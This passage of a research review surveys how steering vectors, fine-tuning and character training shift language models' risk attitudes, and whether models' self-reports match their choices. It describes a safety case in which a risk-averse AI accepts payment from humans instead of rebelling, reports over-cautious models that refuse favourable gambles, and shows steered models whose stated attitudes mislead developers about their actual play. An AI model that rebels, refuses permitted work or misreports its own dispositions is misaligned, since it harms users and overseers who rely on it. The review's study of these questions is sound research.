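The measure was how many times larger the later sum had to be before the model recommended waiting. Steering toward the short term at layer 40 raised the average across delays from 2.67 to 8.34, and steering toward the long term lowered it to 1.12. With a ten-year delay, the model steered toward the short term still recommended the immediate sum when the later one was 100 times as large. Depending on the layer, the later sum had to be 4.6 to 14.5 times as large under short-term steering as under long-term steering. For random vectors, the same ratio ranged from 0.4 to 1.7.

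None of the training questions asked about sums of money, so this result is better evidence of a general disposition than four gambles can give. It also suggests that a vector built from written answers can affect choices, at least in a larger model. Mráz and Shenk note that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, so the vector may capture those traits as well as patience. They always named the immediate sum first in the money question, and did not compare the vector with a simple instruction to think long-term.

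The strongest settings were very large, at 36% to 63% of the stream's own size. Zhu and colleagues' multiplier of 900 can't be compared with these figures without knowing the length of their vectors. Steering size also had side effects on a travel-planning test, where moderate steering towards the long term raised the share of common-sense checks that Qwen3's plans passed, but the strongest setting lowered it.

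A vector may also fail to change a model's choices even when it marks a distinction that affects people's choices. People tend to take more risk after losing money on paper, but less after settling the loss. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that reliably separated descriptions of open and settled outcomes. They added it while the model chose how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and how risky a slot machine to play.

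The median change in both choices was zero at every steering strength. Steering towards settled outcomes raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, and steering the other way raised it by about 12, so the direction made no clear difference. Only about 480 of the 648 prompts gave usable answers for comparison, partly because steering disrupted the answer format. Gemma's activations contained the distinction between settled and unsettled outcomes, but adding the steering vector did not change the typical bet, much as a vector at right angles to the readout has no effect in the two-number example.

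### When the words and the choices part

Experiments with strategic games show that what a steered model says can poorly predict what it decides. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had Qwen2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas under altruistic and selfish instructions, and used the difference in activations between the two conditions as an altruism vector. In a game where the model divides $100 with a stranger who has no say, its average gift rose from $15 to $55 with the vector at a multiplier of 3.

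Reversing the vector with small negative multipliers made the model slightly more selfish, but below −2 its gifts grew again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not lie on the same line as altruism. The same could be true of caution and boldness, so a risk vector tested in one direction may not have the opposite effect when its sign is reversed.

As the multiplier on their forgiveness vector rose, another language model judged the answers to be more forgiving, but in several games the decisions became less forgiving. When asked whether to trust a partner who had cheated before, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of about $30. The unsteered model tended to sympathise with the partner and consider the possible profit. Forgiving the partner in this game involves taking a risk, and the vector seems to have made the model talk about trust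 without making it more willing to take that risk.

Kocielnik and colleagues produced such splits on purpose by combining a vector that changes play with one that changes questionnaire answers, giving the second the opposite sign. In each of the four models, 69% to 89% of these combinations made the model's answers about itself bolder and its play more cautious, or the reverse. A developer who checks a steered model by asking about its attitude to risk could therefore get cautious answers even though the model plays recklessly.

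### Reasoning models and changed inputs

Most of these experiments take the model's choice from a single answer, but current models usually reason before answering. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was further trained to reason. They built a vector for common errors of judgment, such as ignoring how rare something is. As they changed the vector's strength, the share of answers that showed these errors ranged from 31% to 69% in the Instruct model but varied by only 5 percentage points, in no consistent direction, in the reasoning model.

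The vector came from activations recorded before the model began writing. Liu and Sreedhar found that the directions separating biased from unbiased answers shift during the reasoning, which may explain why a fixed vector becomes less effective. They limit their conclusion to this method and do not rule out vectors that change as the model writes.

A model's attitude to gambles can shift even when it reasons before choosing. *Sparks of Rationality* tested emotion vectors on Qwen3-4B with reasoning turned on. A fear vector made the model gamble less, and the shift grew smoothly with the vector's multiplier, but the model still gambled more when the odds were better. A prompt to feel afraid stopped it from gambling at all.

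The prompt and the vector also led to different written reasoning. After the prompt, Qwen3 wrote calmly that the user wanted it to show fear and that it should therefore avoid gambles. With the vector, its reasoning took on a frightened tone. The prompt thus worked more like a rule, while the vector changed the trade-off between safety and payoff. However, the vector's effects were smaller and less reliable, and both methods slightly reduced how consistently the model's choices satisfied the axioms of rational choice.

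A vector that works on one wording may fail on another. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested five models on yes-or-no questions about personality and goals, then used automatic tools to misspell words or replace them with synonyms. Steering usually became weaker and sometimes pushed the answer the wrong way. The layer selected by a standard method also shifted by up to 17 layers.

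The tools searched for the changes most likely to defeat the steering, so ordinary typing errors would probably weaken it less. None of the questions involved gambles. But Zhu and colleagues chose their layer using a few carefully worded prompts, and such changes can make that layer a poor one to steer.

Steering calibrated in conversation may need recalibrating for agents. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, points out that researchers tune steering almost entirely on single replies, while businesses increasingly use the same models as agents that call tools over many steps. For a trading agent, a multiplier that gives the right switching point on one coin flip would need testing again on the sequences of trades the agent makes.

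## Training a chosen risk attitude into the weights

Fine-tuning, unlike a steering vector, makes a lasting change to the model's weights. Some researchers have used it to aim for a particular risk attitude, and others have found that it can shift a model's risk attitude by accident.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect questions and the answers they want, then adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. The training program minimises −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model assigns to the wanted answer y. This loss is 1.61 when the probability is 20% and 0.11 when it is 90%.

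Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a preferred answer y and a rejected answer n for each question. It minimises

−ln σ(b × [ln(p(y)/p(n)) − ln(p₀(y)/p₀(n))])

In this formula, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, b is a setting, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The term in square brackets measures how far training has moved the odds towards the preferred answer. If the original model gave each answer 50% and the trained model gives the preferred answer 90%, the term is ln 9, or about 2.2. DPO trains on the contrast between two answers, so it suits a choice between two gambles.

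Most of the experiments below save computing power with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two smaller matrices to it, for example 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have about 131,000. Removing the addition restores the original model.

### Caution as a by-product of safety training

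In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five tasks, 100 times each. The models named their own risk attitude, rated their willingness to take risks, put part of a sum into a bet, picked one of six coin flips, and divided money between shares and Treasury bonds. Models that ranked as safer on a public leaderboard also tended to be more cautious, but the link was weak. In two of the tasks, the safety ranking explained only 8% to 9% of the variation in the caution ranking.

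To test for a causal link, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned five models from before 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They trained the models on 178 short exchanges that illustrate harmless, helpful and honest answers, such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb, and then repeated the gambling tasks.

The effects were clearest in Mistral-7B, which at first picked the harmless, helpful or honest answer only about half the time. After training on all three qualities, its average self-rated willingness to take risks fell from 6.28 to 4.05 out of 10, and its allocation to shares fell from 5.84 to 3.49 out of 10. In the betting task, its stake fell from $5.65 to $1.05 when it had $10 to bet, and from $58.75 to nothing when it had $100.

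That last result is surprising because the bet was favourable. It had a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing the stake, for an average gain of about 16 cents per dollar. A CARA agent with a = 0.01 would stake about $6. Even a far more cautious CARA agent would stake something, because a small enough stake in a favourable bet is always worth taking. Perhaps the training taught Mistral a rule against betting. Mistral may also have treated the winnings as including the stake, in which case the bet loses money on average and staking nothing is sensible.

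Ouyang and colleagues also told the models to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The original Mistral staked $8.16, $7.16 and $1.78 respectively, while the fully trained version staked nothing under any of the three instructions. The researchers conclude that the caution persists despite such prompts.

When allocating money to shares, the original model scored 7.23, 4.32 and 3.56 under the three instructions, and the trained model scored 3.92, 3.43 and 3.61. The trained model's scores hardly changed whether it was told to be bold or cautious, so another possible reading is that it became worse at following instructions about risk. Whether the trained attitude persisted also depended on the training data. A version trained only on harmlessness staked $9.00 when told to be risk-loving, more than the original model did.

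Across the five models, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in the ethics score reduces risk-taking by 2% to 8%. Each model contributes hundreds of answers but only one change in its ethics score, so the estimate rests on five such changes. The training also lowered Mistral's score on a test of positive sentiment from 70% to 17%, and a less positive model might well bet less. Training a copy on the same number of examples unrelated to ethics would be an obvious check.

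This finding may not describe current models. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 and other recent models come close to maximising expected value on simple gambles, although their developers still use safety training. If such training does make models more cautious, training in reasoning can apparently outweigh it. Excessive caution is still a practical concern for anyone who fine-tunes a small model for finance. When Ouyang and colleagues had models predict companies' investment from transcripts of earnings calls, heavily aligned versions predicted too little investment, although light alignment sometimes improved the forecasts.

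### Training on the choices of a target agent

Wang and colleagues found that sample choices in the prompt had no effect. They also fine-tuned on such choices, using SFT and DPO to train six small models towards each of six target utility functions.

Three targets have constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), so their caution scales with the size of the payoffs. Two have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Wang and colleagues divided payoffs by 250 before applying the CARA formula, so their parameters of 0.1 and 2 correspond to a = 0.0004 and a = 0.008 per dollar. The last target follows prospect theory and treats anything below $500 as a loss.

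The table shows how often the trained models matched their target on new pairs, averaged over the six models. The targets' choices are partly random, so the best attainable score is below 100%. The second column makes the targets comparable by giving each target's certainty equivalent for a coin flip between $250 and $750, which has an expected value of $500.

| Target | Value of the coin flip | SFT | DPO | Best attainable |
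|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRRA, 1 | $433 | 83.2% | 89.7% | 94.3% |
| CRRA, 0.71 | $452 | 83.7% | 90.5% | 96.8% |
| CRRA, −5 | $668 | 87.7% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| CARA, 0.1 | $488 | 79.2% | 91.9% | 98.7% |
| CARA, 2 | $334 | 80.0% | 88.8% | 98.6% |
| Prospect theory | $442 | 82.5% | 88.6% | 94.7% |

DPO beat SFT in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target, and its results varied less between models. With SFT, agreement with the milder CARA target ranged from 58% for the small DeepSeek model to 97% for the mathematical version of Qwen, while with DPO it ranged from 88% to 96%.

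These scores are good evidence that training can set the direction of a risk attitude and roughly its strength, but weaker evidence that it can set the strength precisely. The coin flip is worth $433 under the first target and $452 under the second, so the two imply the same choice in most pairs, and a model that matches one of them 90% of the time could match the other about as well. A sharper test would use only pairs where the two targets imply different choices.

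The trained models kept much of their accuracy when the number of options rose from two to four. With four options, DPO models matched their targets in 71% to 94% of questions, compared with 25% for guessing. The training carried over less well to other kinds of risk. Wang and colleagues gave versions of Qwen2.5-7B a questionnaire about 30 everyday risks. The versions differed most on financial risks, such as betting a day's income on a horse race, and much less on health, recreation, ethics and social life. This may be an advantage for an investment adviser, since clients who want riskier portfolios probably don't want riskier advice about their health and safety.

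Even within finance, training on pairs of gambles had a limited effect on other questions. On the 13-item questionnaire for financial planners, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had scored 15.9 with a cautious prompt and 44.6 with an aggressive one. Training it towards a CRRA coefficient of −5, at which an agent values a 50% chance of $100 at $89, raised its score only from 22.7 to 28.1. Training towards the mildly risk-averse target of 0.71 also raised it slightly, to 23.6. This training mainly changes the model's choices between gambles, whereas a prompt that describes a daredevil affects all its answers.

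### Hitting a number

Buchanan and Foster aimed for exact values of β, the weight on risk in their portfolio formula. Instead of training Llama 3.1 8B to pick the right letter, they trained it to produce the right gap between the logits of the two letters:

target gap = κ × [(μ_A − μ_B) − β(R_A − R_B)]

Here R is μ² + σ², and κ sets how strongly a difference in value affects the logits. The training program penalises the squared difference between the actual logit gap and this target, or uses a close variant that penalises large errors less. A logit gap carries more information than a choice because it also specifies how close the decision should be.

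The target β values were 0.0001 (almost risk-neutral) and 0.0045. On new portfolios, the trained models had β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the targets are about four standard errors away, given the printed standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017. The misses are tiny in practice. When the models compare a cautious portfolio (a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation) with a bold one (12% and 30%), the errors in β are equivalent to about 0.01 and 0.05 percentage points of return.

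According to its fitted parameters, Llama would have chosen the bold portfolio about 48% of the time before training. The version trained towards a β of 0.0045 would choose it about 79% of the time, and the nearly risk-neutral version 99.7%. Part of this change comes from κ, which rose from 0.04 to between 0.7 and 1, so the trained models more consistently choose the option they prefer. Both targets are below Llama's default β of 0.0091, so the experiment shows that training can make this model less risk-averse by a chosen amount, but it doesn't test whether training can make it more risk-averse.

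The model could reach the target β and still choose inconsistently. An earlier version of the training also produced a β of 0.0001, but the model scored only 0.61 on treating identical portfolios alike and 0.36 on ignoring a useless third option. Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for favouring an option because of its letter and for changing the odds between two options when a worse one is added. They also enlarged the training data and reset κ. The scores rose to 0.99 and 0.95. The training took less than three hours, so a developer with open weights could repeat it for each client.

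All of this concerns one kind of question, answered with one letter. The new portfolios had the same form as the training portfolios, with different numbers.

### Training a character that is risk-averse

A developer who wants a risk attitude to hold across many kinds of decision can train the model on a description of the attitude instead of on sample choices. Dhoot and colleagues wrote a constitution of at least eight statements, including "I am risk-averse, not timid". It specifies CARA with a = 0.01 per dollar, requires the model to write out the expected utility of each option before choosing, and limits the caution to the model's own resources. When the model acts for a user, it should follow the user's attitude to risk.

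They trained this character into the weights by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The teacher is the original model with the constitution in its system prompt, and the student is the same model with a LoRA adapter and no system prompt. The student answers a question, and the teacher then assigns a probability to each token of that answer. If the student wrote "decline" with a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the difference in logarithms is ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.1, so training makes the word more likely. If the student wrote "gamble" with a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 10%, the difference is −1.6, so training makes the word less likely.

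This training needs no labelled answers. The 960 training questions were open-ended, such as whether to leave a secure job for a riskier one with a 20% raise. None offered a menu of gambles with stated probabilities, so the test format was new to the student.

The main measure is the cooperate rate, the share of test questions on which the model picks the option that a CARA agent with a = 0.01 would pick. The name comes from the safety case for risk-averse AI systems, in which that option stands for accepting a modest payment from humans instead of rebelling. Dhoot and colleagues averaged this rate over three sets of questions with rising stakes. They also varied the format by hiding the decision inside a longer task, requiring a tool call, replacing probabilities with words such as "likely", or asking the model to divide a budget. The table gives each model's results with the constitution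 that worked best for it on the menus.

| Model | Menus: original | Menus: trained | Menus: prompted | New formats: original | New formats: trained | New formats: prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% | 55% | 90% | 82% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% | 28% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% | 47% | 77% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% | 53% | 75% | 85% |

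On the menus, the prompt worked about equally well in all four models, but training brought only the two Gemma models up to the level of their teachers. The content of the constitutions mattered. In the controls, training on a character who looks after a small-town mineral collection left the Gemma models at about 20%, far below the risk-averse versions, and training on a risk-seeking character brought them close to zero.

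A high cooperate rate does not show that a model has learned the value 0.01. In one question, the model has $70,000. Option A has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. Option B has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The CARA agent chooses A because gains beyond a few hundred dollars add almost nothing to its utility. It gives up about $665,000 in average payoff to reduce the chance of losing everything by eight percentage points. A model with no utility function would also choose A if it always picked the option with the smaller chance of losing everything.

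### Why Qwen seemed to learn less

Dhoot and colleagues conclude that the character is much easier to distil into Gemma than into Qwen. But in the new formats, the trained Qwen models reached 90% and 95%, outscoring their own prompted teachers and both Gemma models.

The instructions may explain the difference. The system prompt for the menus instructed every model to think briefly, leave out its calculations and return only a label. The new formats had no such prompt, and the Qwen students' typical answer to a budget question was 2,451 tokens long for the larger model and 3,924 for the smaller. The students may have learned to calculate expected utility, as the constitution requires, and then had no room to do so on the menus. The prompted teachers still did well on the menus, perhaps because they were given the constitution's explicit instruction to calculate. Giving the trained models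 the menus without the system prompt would test this explanation.

The LoRA adapters also covered fewer parts of the Qwen models, because some of those models' attention layers have a different structure. Dhoot and colleagues' comparison of model families therefore can't fully separate the effect of the model family from the effect of adapter coverage.

### What mattered in the constitution and the training

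The twelve constitutions differed in style, in the number of worked examples and in whether they listed values of the utility curve. Half stated the character as identity ("I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control"), and the other half gave procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control"). Identity statements led to a higher average cooperate rate than procedures in every model, by 23 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, 6 in Gemma-4-12B and 4 in each Qwen model.

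The constitution's style made almost no difference when the constitution was in the prompt, so it must affect what the student learns. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that a statement of identity is evidence about the whole character, while a procedure covers one kind of situation. The open-ended training questions contained few formal gambles, so a rule about gambles would rarely have applied.

Worked examples often made results worse, even though half of them favoured the safe option and half the gamble. In Gemma-4-31B, the average rate fell from 77% with no examples to 61% with two and 68% with four. The effects were small in the Qwen models, and the best constitution for the larger one had four examples. Listing values of the utility curve helped only some models.

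The amount of training mattered more than any of these choices. With its best constitution, Gemma-4-31B had a cooperate rate of 21% after training on 2 million tokens of its own answers, 31% after 4 million and 74% after 8 million, and it ended at 91%. Gemma-4-12B jumped from 20% to 83% between 4 and 8 million. A developer who stopped at 4 million tokens would have concluded that the method barely works. But Qwen3.5-9B peaked at 1 or 2 million tokens and then declined.

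Each constitution had only one training run per model, and results fluctuated during training. One version of Gemma-4-31B went from 79% at 10 million tokens to 52% at 20 million, then rose to 67% by the end. The effect of style in that model is probably real because it is averaged over twelve runs, but differences of a few points could easily be noise.

### When caution goes too far

A CARA agent should accept good gambles as well as refuse bad ones. Dhoot and colleagues tested this with 64 questions in which the gamble is the right choice for a = 0.01 but the wrong one for a = 0.1. The two Qwen students chose the gamble on 97% and 98% of the questions, and Gemma-4-12B chose it on 59%, about the same as its teacher.

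Gemma-4-31B, the best student on the menus, never took the gamble, although its teacher took it every time. When asked to divide a budget, it always chose an amount closer to the optimum for a = 0.1 than to the correct amount. It typically put nothing into the gamble, though the right share was usually about 13%. Its typical answer was two tokens long. The student had apparently learned "I am risk-averse" but not "not timid", nor the calculation needed to distinguish the two. A model that answers immediately can follow a rule to choose the safe option, but it cannot work out when a gamble becomes worth taking.

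Dhoot and colleagues also trained each model on sample choices, using SFT and DPO on low-stakes questions in the menu format. The best of these versions beat character training on the menus in both Qwen models but lost to it in both Gemma models. When the Qwen models had to divide a budget instead of choosing from a menu, the SFT versions failed in the opposite direction, answering in nine tokens and putting the whole budget into the gamble.

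The attitude also transferred unevenly across resources. In Gemma-4-31B, the cooperate rate for gambles over hours of computing time rose from 23% to 81%, but it stayed at 15% for lives saved and rose only from 21% to 26% for a user's money. The small rise for a user's money is weak transfer by the test's measure, but it may be the intended behavior, because under the constitution the model should not impose its caution on users. In Gemma-4-12B, the rate for a user's money rose from 23% to 57%, which would be a fault in a financial adviser whose client wanted the highest average return.

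### A preference for immediate reward

One clear side effect of the training was that all four models more often preferred an immediate reward to a better one later. Dhoot and colleagues asked 1,000 questions about this choice. Averaged over the twelve constitutions, the share of answers favouring the immediate reward rose from 55% to 68% in Qwen3.5-9B, from 33% to 72% in Qwen3.8-27B, from 25% to 43% in Gemma-4-12B and from 7% to 26% in Gemma-4-31B.

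Risk aversion explains only part of this impatience. In Qwen3.8-27B, the mineral collector's constitution raised the share to 53%, about half of the full effect, so distillation itself may make that model less patient. The same constitution had no such effect in Gemma-4-31B. Some impatience might also follow from the target risk attitude, because an agent that gains almost nothing from money beyond a few hundred dollars has little reason to wait for a larger sum, and later rewards are often less certain. Developers who want a cautious model that still plans ahead would have to train for patience separately.

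Other changes were smaller or differed between models. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original, so the added caution did not come with a general loss of ability.

### Choosing between a prompt, a vector and training

The figures below come from different models and tests, so they show what each method tends to do well rather than a strict ranking.

| Method | Precision | Persistence | Transfer | Side effects |
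|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Adjectives set only the direction; a constitution with the CARA formula reached 85% to 88% on menus | While the text stays in place | 73% to 92% in new formats | Can turn a preference into a rule |
| Steering vector | Fan and colleagues set a switching point to within about 2 tokens, on one coin flip | While the operator adds the vector | In Kocielnik and colleagues' tests, vectors from one game kept 7% of their effect in another | Strong settings can disrupt answers and comparisons of payoffs |
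| Fine-tuning on choices | Buchanan and Foster came within 13% of their targets; DPO models matched 89% to 97% of choices on average | Until someone retrains the model | Good on similar menus, weak beyond finance, 46% to 85% in new formats | Some models repeat the training template in unrelated tasks |
| Character training | 39% to 91% on menus | Until someone retrains the model | 75% to 95% in new formats | Over-caution in some models, more preference for immediate reward |

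Results are most precise on tests that closely resemble the calibration or training data. A bank that needs one model to rank portfolios by a known formula could use Buchanan and Foster's method and check the result directly. For an agent that meets risks in many forms, a full constitution in the system prompt is a strong option. It needs no training, and in three of the four models it led to almost no over-caution on the 64 favourable gambles. Character training is worthwhile when the developer cannot rely on the prompt staying in place, for instance after releasing open weights. The developer then has to test the trained model on gambles it should accept, because Gemma-4-31B refused all of them, which could not have been predicted from its score on the menus.

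## What trained models say about their own risk attitude

Asking a trained model what its risk attitude is would be quicker for developers than testing it on hundreds of gambles. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can answer correctly even when its training never described the attitude in words.

Researchers fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, on a small set of multiple-choice questions. One version learned always to pick the riskier option and another always to pick the safer one. In one question, the model chose between meme A, which would certainly get 100 likes, and meme B, which would get either 1,000 or none. The model had to answer with a single letter, and the risky option was sometimes A and sometimes B. The questions didn't label either option as risky.

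After this training, the researchers asked the risk-trained model to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking". The version trained on safe options described itself as cautious. Neither description appeared in the training data or the question.

However, "risk-seeking" may be an exaggeration. If meme B's two outcomes are equally likely, it averages 500 likes, so a risk-neutral agent would also choose it. The choice shows risk seeking only if the chance of 1,000 likes is below 10%. Training also did not target a particular certainty equivalent, because the correct answer was always the riskier option.

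### One layer and one vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what such training changes inside Google's Gemma 3 12B. In preliminary work for the paper, the team used 288 questions of this kind and kept a fifth for testing. With LoRA adapters on every layer, the model picked the kind of option it was trained to pick in about 97% of the test questions. An adapter on a single layer near the middle of the network worked about as well and also changed how the model described itself.

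An adapter can add a different vector to the model's activations at each token. To see what this one added, Wang, Engels and colleagues compared the model's activations on unrelated text with and without the adapter at layer 22. The differences lay along almost the same line at every token, so the adapter was working as a steering vector. For the safety-trained model, the words closest to this vector included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce".

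They then froze the whole model and trained only a vector, which they added just before the answer. This vector shifted the self-descriptions at least as much as the adapter did. It also worked on the test questions, where always choosing A would have been right only about half the time. The main objection to Zhu and colleagues' steering results therefore doesn't apply to this vector.

One vector is enough, but different vectors can work. In the preliminary work, the directly trained vector and the one extracted from the adapter were about 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). They still clearly overlap, since random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0.

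Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on the 2024 model Gemma-2-9B with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, which could only add multiples of a single vector to the output of one layer. They asked the model whether it preferred risk or safety, how it thought they had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries, and where it stood on a scale from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking).

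All the responses matched the training, whether the researchers used the rank-1 adapter, a much larger adapter on every layer or a steering vector. These perfect scores confirm the basic result but cannot show whether one method works better than another. The researchers also trained only towards risk, and the paper reports no score for the untrained model.

### Whether agreement between words and choices shows introspection

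If one steering vector changes both a model's choices and its self-description, the two can agree even when the model doesn't use either one to produce the other. Later layers convert the residual stream into an answer of A or B when the prompt offers gambles, and into a word such as "bold" when the prompt asks about the model. A vector that has a component along the directions used for each answer will shift both.

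Researchers disagree about whether to call this introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the steering result as evidence that this kind of self-knowledge comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) count a report as introspection only if it depends on internal states that the input does not reveal, and if the model represents those states as its own rather than merely using them.

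The question contains no information about the training, so the risk self-reports appear to meet the first condition. They do not show that the second is met. Singh and colleagues point out that a model also uses its internal states when it judges whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, defend a less demanding standard. They count a self-report as introspection if it is accurate and comes from the process it describes. They treat a cause shared by the report and the choice as evidence for this, so in their view the single vector supports the self-report instead of undermining it.

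A model can learn to choose well long before it can describe how it chooses. One study trained Qwen3-32B to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with random weights for five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. In separate conversations, the model had to state these weights, a task it had not been trained to do. Early in training, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the targets but only about 0.25 with the weights it stated. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

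Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 pairs of adapters. Both adapters in a pair made similarly good choices, but only one reported them accurately. Choosing and reporting relied on more of the same components in the accurate adapters (average similarity 0.34) than in the inaccurate ones (0.08). The two groups' scores overlapped, so the method cannot yet reliably tell whether an individual model's reports are accurate.

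This is stronger evidence of self-knowledge than the risk experiments provide. A model needs specific information about what it has learned to state five random weights, while a general shift in tone could be enough for it to choose between calling itself bold and calling itself cautious.

The single vector also suggests that fine-tuning and steering can act on the same internal quantity. Wang, Engels and colleagues' vector worked in a model whose weights had not changed, so it must have used a link between risky choices and bold self-descriptions that already existed. But the training target, always taking the riskier option, was simple. A CARA agent accepts some gambles and refuses others, and it is unclear whether a constant vector could produce that pattern.

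### Risk attitude or general tone

Wang, Engels and colleagues propose that the vector represents a general concept that the model already uses in many tasks. The concept might be a risk attitude, a bold or timid character, or something as broad as "less". In the meme question, the safe option offers less than the largest prize, and on a scale from 0 to 100 a cautious model gives a lower number. A vector that pushed the model toward smaller quantities could explain both answers, but not the choice of the word "safety" over "risk".

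Kocielnik and colleagues removed superficial cues from vectors built from instructions to take or avoid risk. Afterward, the vectors' effect on the card and balloon games was no longer distinguishable from that of random vectors, even at eight times the usual strength. Most of the loss came from removing cues about quantity.

The preliminary work on Gemma 3 gives another reason for doubt. The team rewrote its ten questions about the model's risk attitude to remove the word "you", and the results changed little. They saw this as evidence against a separate mechanism for self-awareness. The result also fits the idea that the vector changes how the model answers any question about risk, whoever the question is about.

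The concept does not seem to be recklessness in general, though it could still be a narrower kind of boldness. Bozoukov and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code, and the vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly at right angles. When they used the insecure-code vectors on the risk questions, only 10% to 11% of the answers described the model as risk-seeking.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training one model to take risks with money but play safe with computing time, and a second model to do the opposite. Guaranteed amounts of money could be given in cents and the gambles' prizes in dollars, so that the safe option often had the larger number. Researchers would then ask each model about its own attitude to risk with each resource, and about that of AI agents in general.

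Only a self-report that depends on the model's own attitude should differ by resource when the question is about the model and not when it is about other AI agents. If training had changed only a general tone, each model would describe itself as equally bold about money and computing time. If training had changed how the model talks about these resources, its descriptions would differ by resource, but it would describe other agents in much the same way as itself.

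### Whether untrained models' statements predict their choices

Kocielnik and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that models without special training show a weaker link between how they describe their risk attitude and what they choose. The vectors that changed choices in games were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-descriptions in questionnaires, and removing the overlap left 92% to 102% of their effects.

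This seems to conflict with the single-vector result in Gemma 3. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen a link that is weak in the original model, but the vector that worked in a frozen model is evidence against this. The data may explain the difference, because a vector built from one game can be specific to that game, while one that works on hundreds of varied scenarios has to represent something more general. A more general vector is also more likely to affect how a model describes itself.

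In an early study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) asked 30 models whether they were risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The models then decided how much of $10 to put into a bet with equal chances of doubling or losing the stake. Those that called themselves more risk-loving bet more, including when the sums were 10 and 50 times as large. The study is an earlier version of the researchers' paper on safety training.

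The comparison was between models, all from 2024 or earlier. A generally cautious writing style could produce cautious answers to both questions without any self-knowledge. Comparisons within a model, which test whether its choices change when its statements do, have given weaker results.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in several tasks, including a card game about risk. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction found in humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This was a hard test, because broad traits also predict specific actions poorly in people.

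In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) used an easier test, asking 11 models what they intended to do in the card game itself. Stated intention and risk taken correlated at 0.22 when both were in the same conversation and at 0.12 when they were in separate ones. In people, intentions and behaviour typically correlate at about 0.47.

Neither measure was stable, which is part of the problem. A model's stated intentions in one kind of session correlated at only 0.23 with those in the other, and its play correlated at 0.41. With measures this unstable, even a perfect underlying link between intentions and play would produce a correlation of only about 0.31, the square root of 0.23 × 0.41. Personas didn't strengthen the link in the card game. That fits the earlier finding that Llama labelled most women risk-averse but did not invest that way on their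 behalf.

Even an accurate prediction may not come from self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would show behaviours such as giving in to a user who wrongly corrects them. None of its nine tests involved gambles, but its comparisons would suit a study of risk. The table shows how well each source predicted a model's behaviour across different situations.

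| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
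| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' descriptions of themselves seem to reflect how AI systems usually behave, but little of how the models differ from one another. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions, but also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before fine-tuning. A developer who trains a model to report its risk attitude would have to measure that attitude again afterwards.

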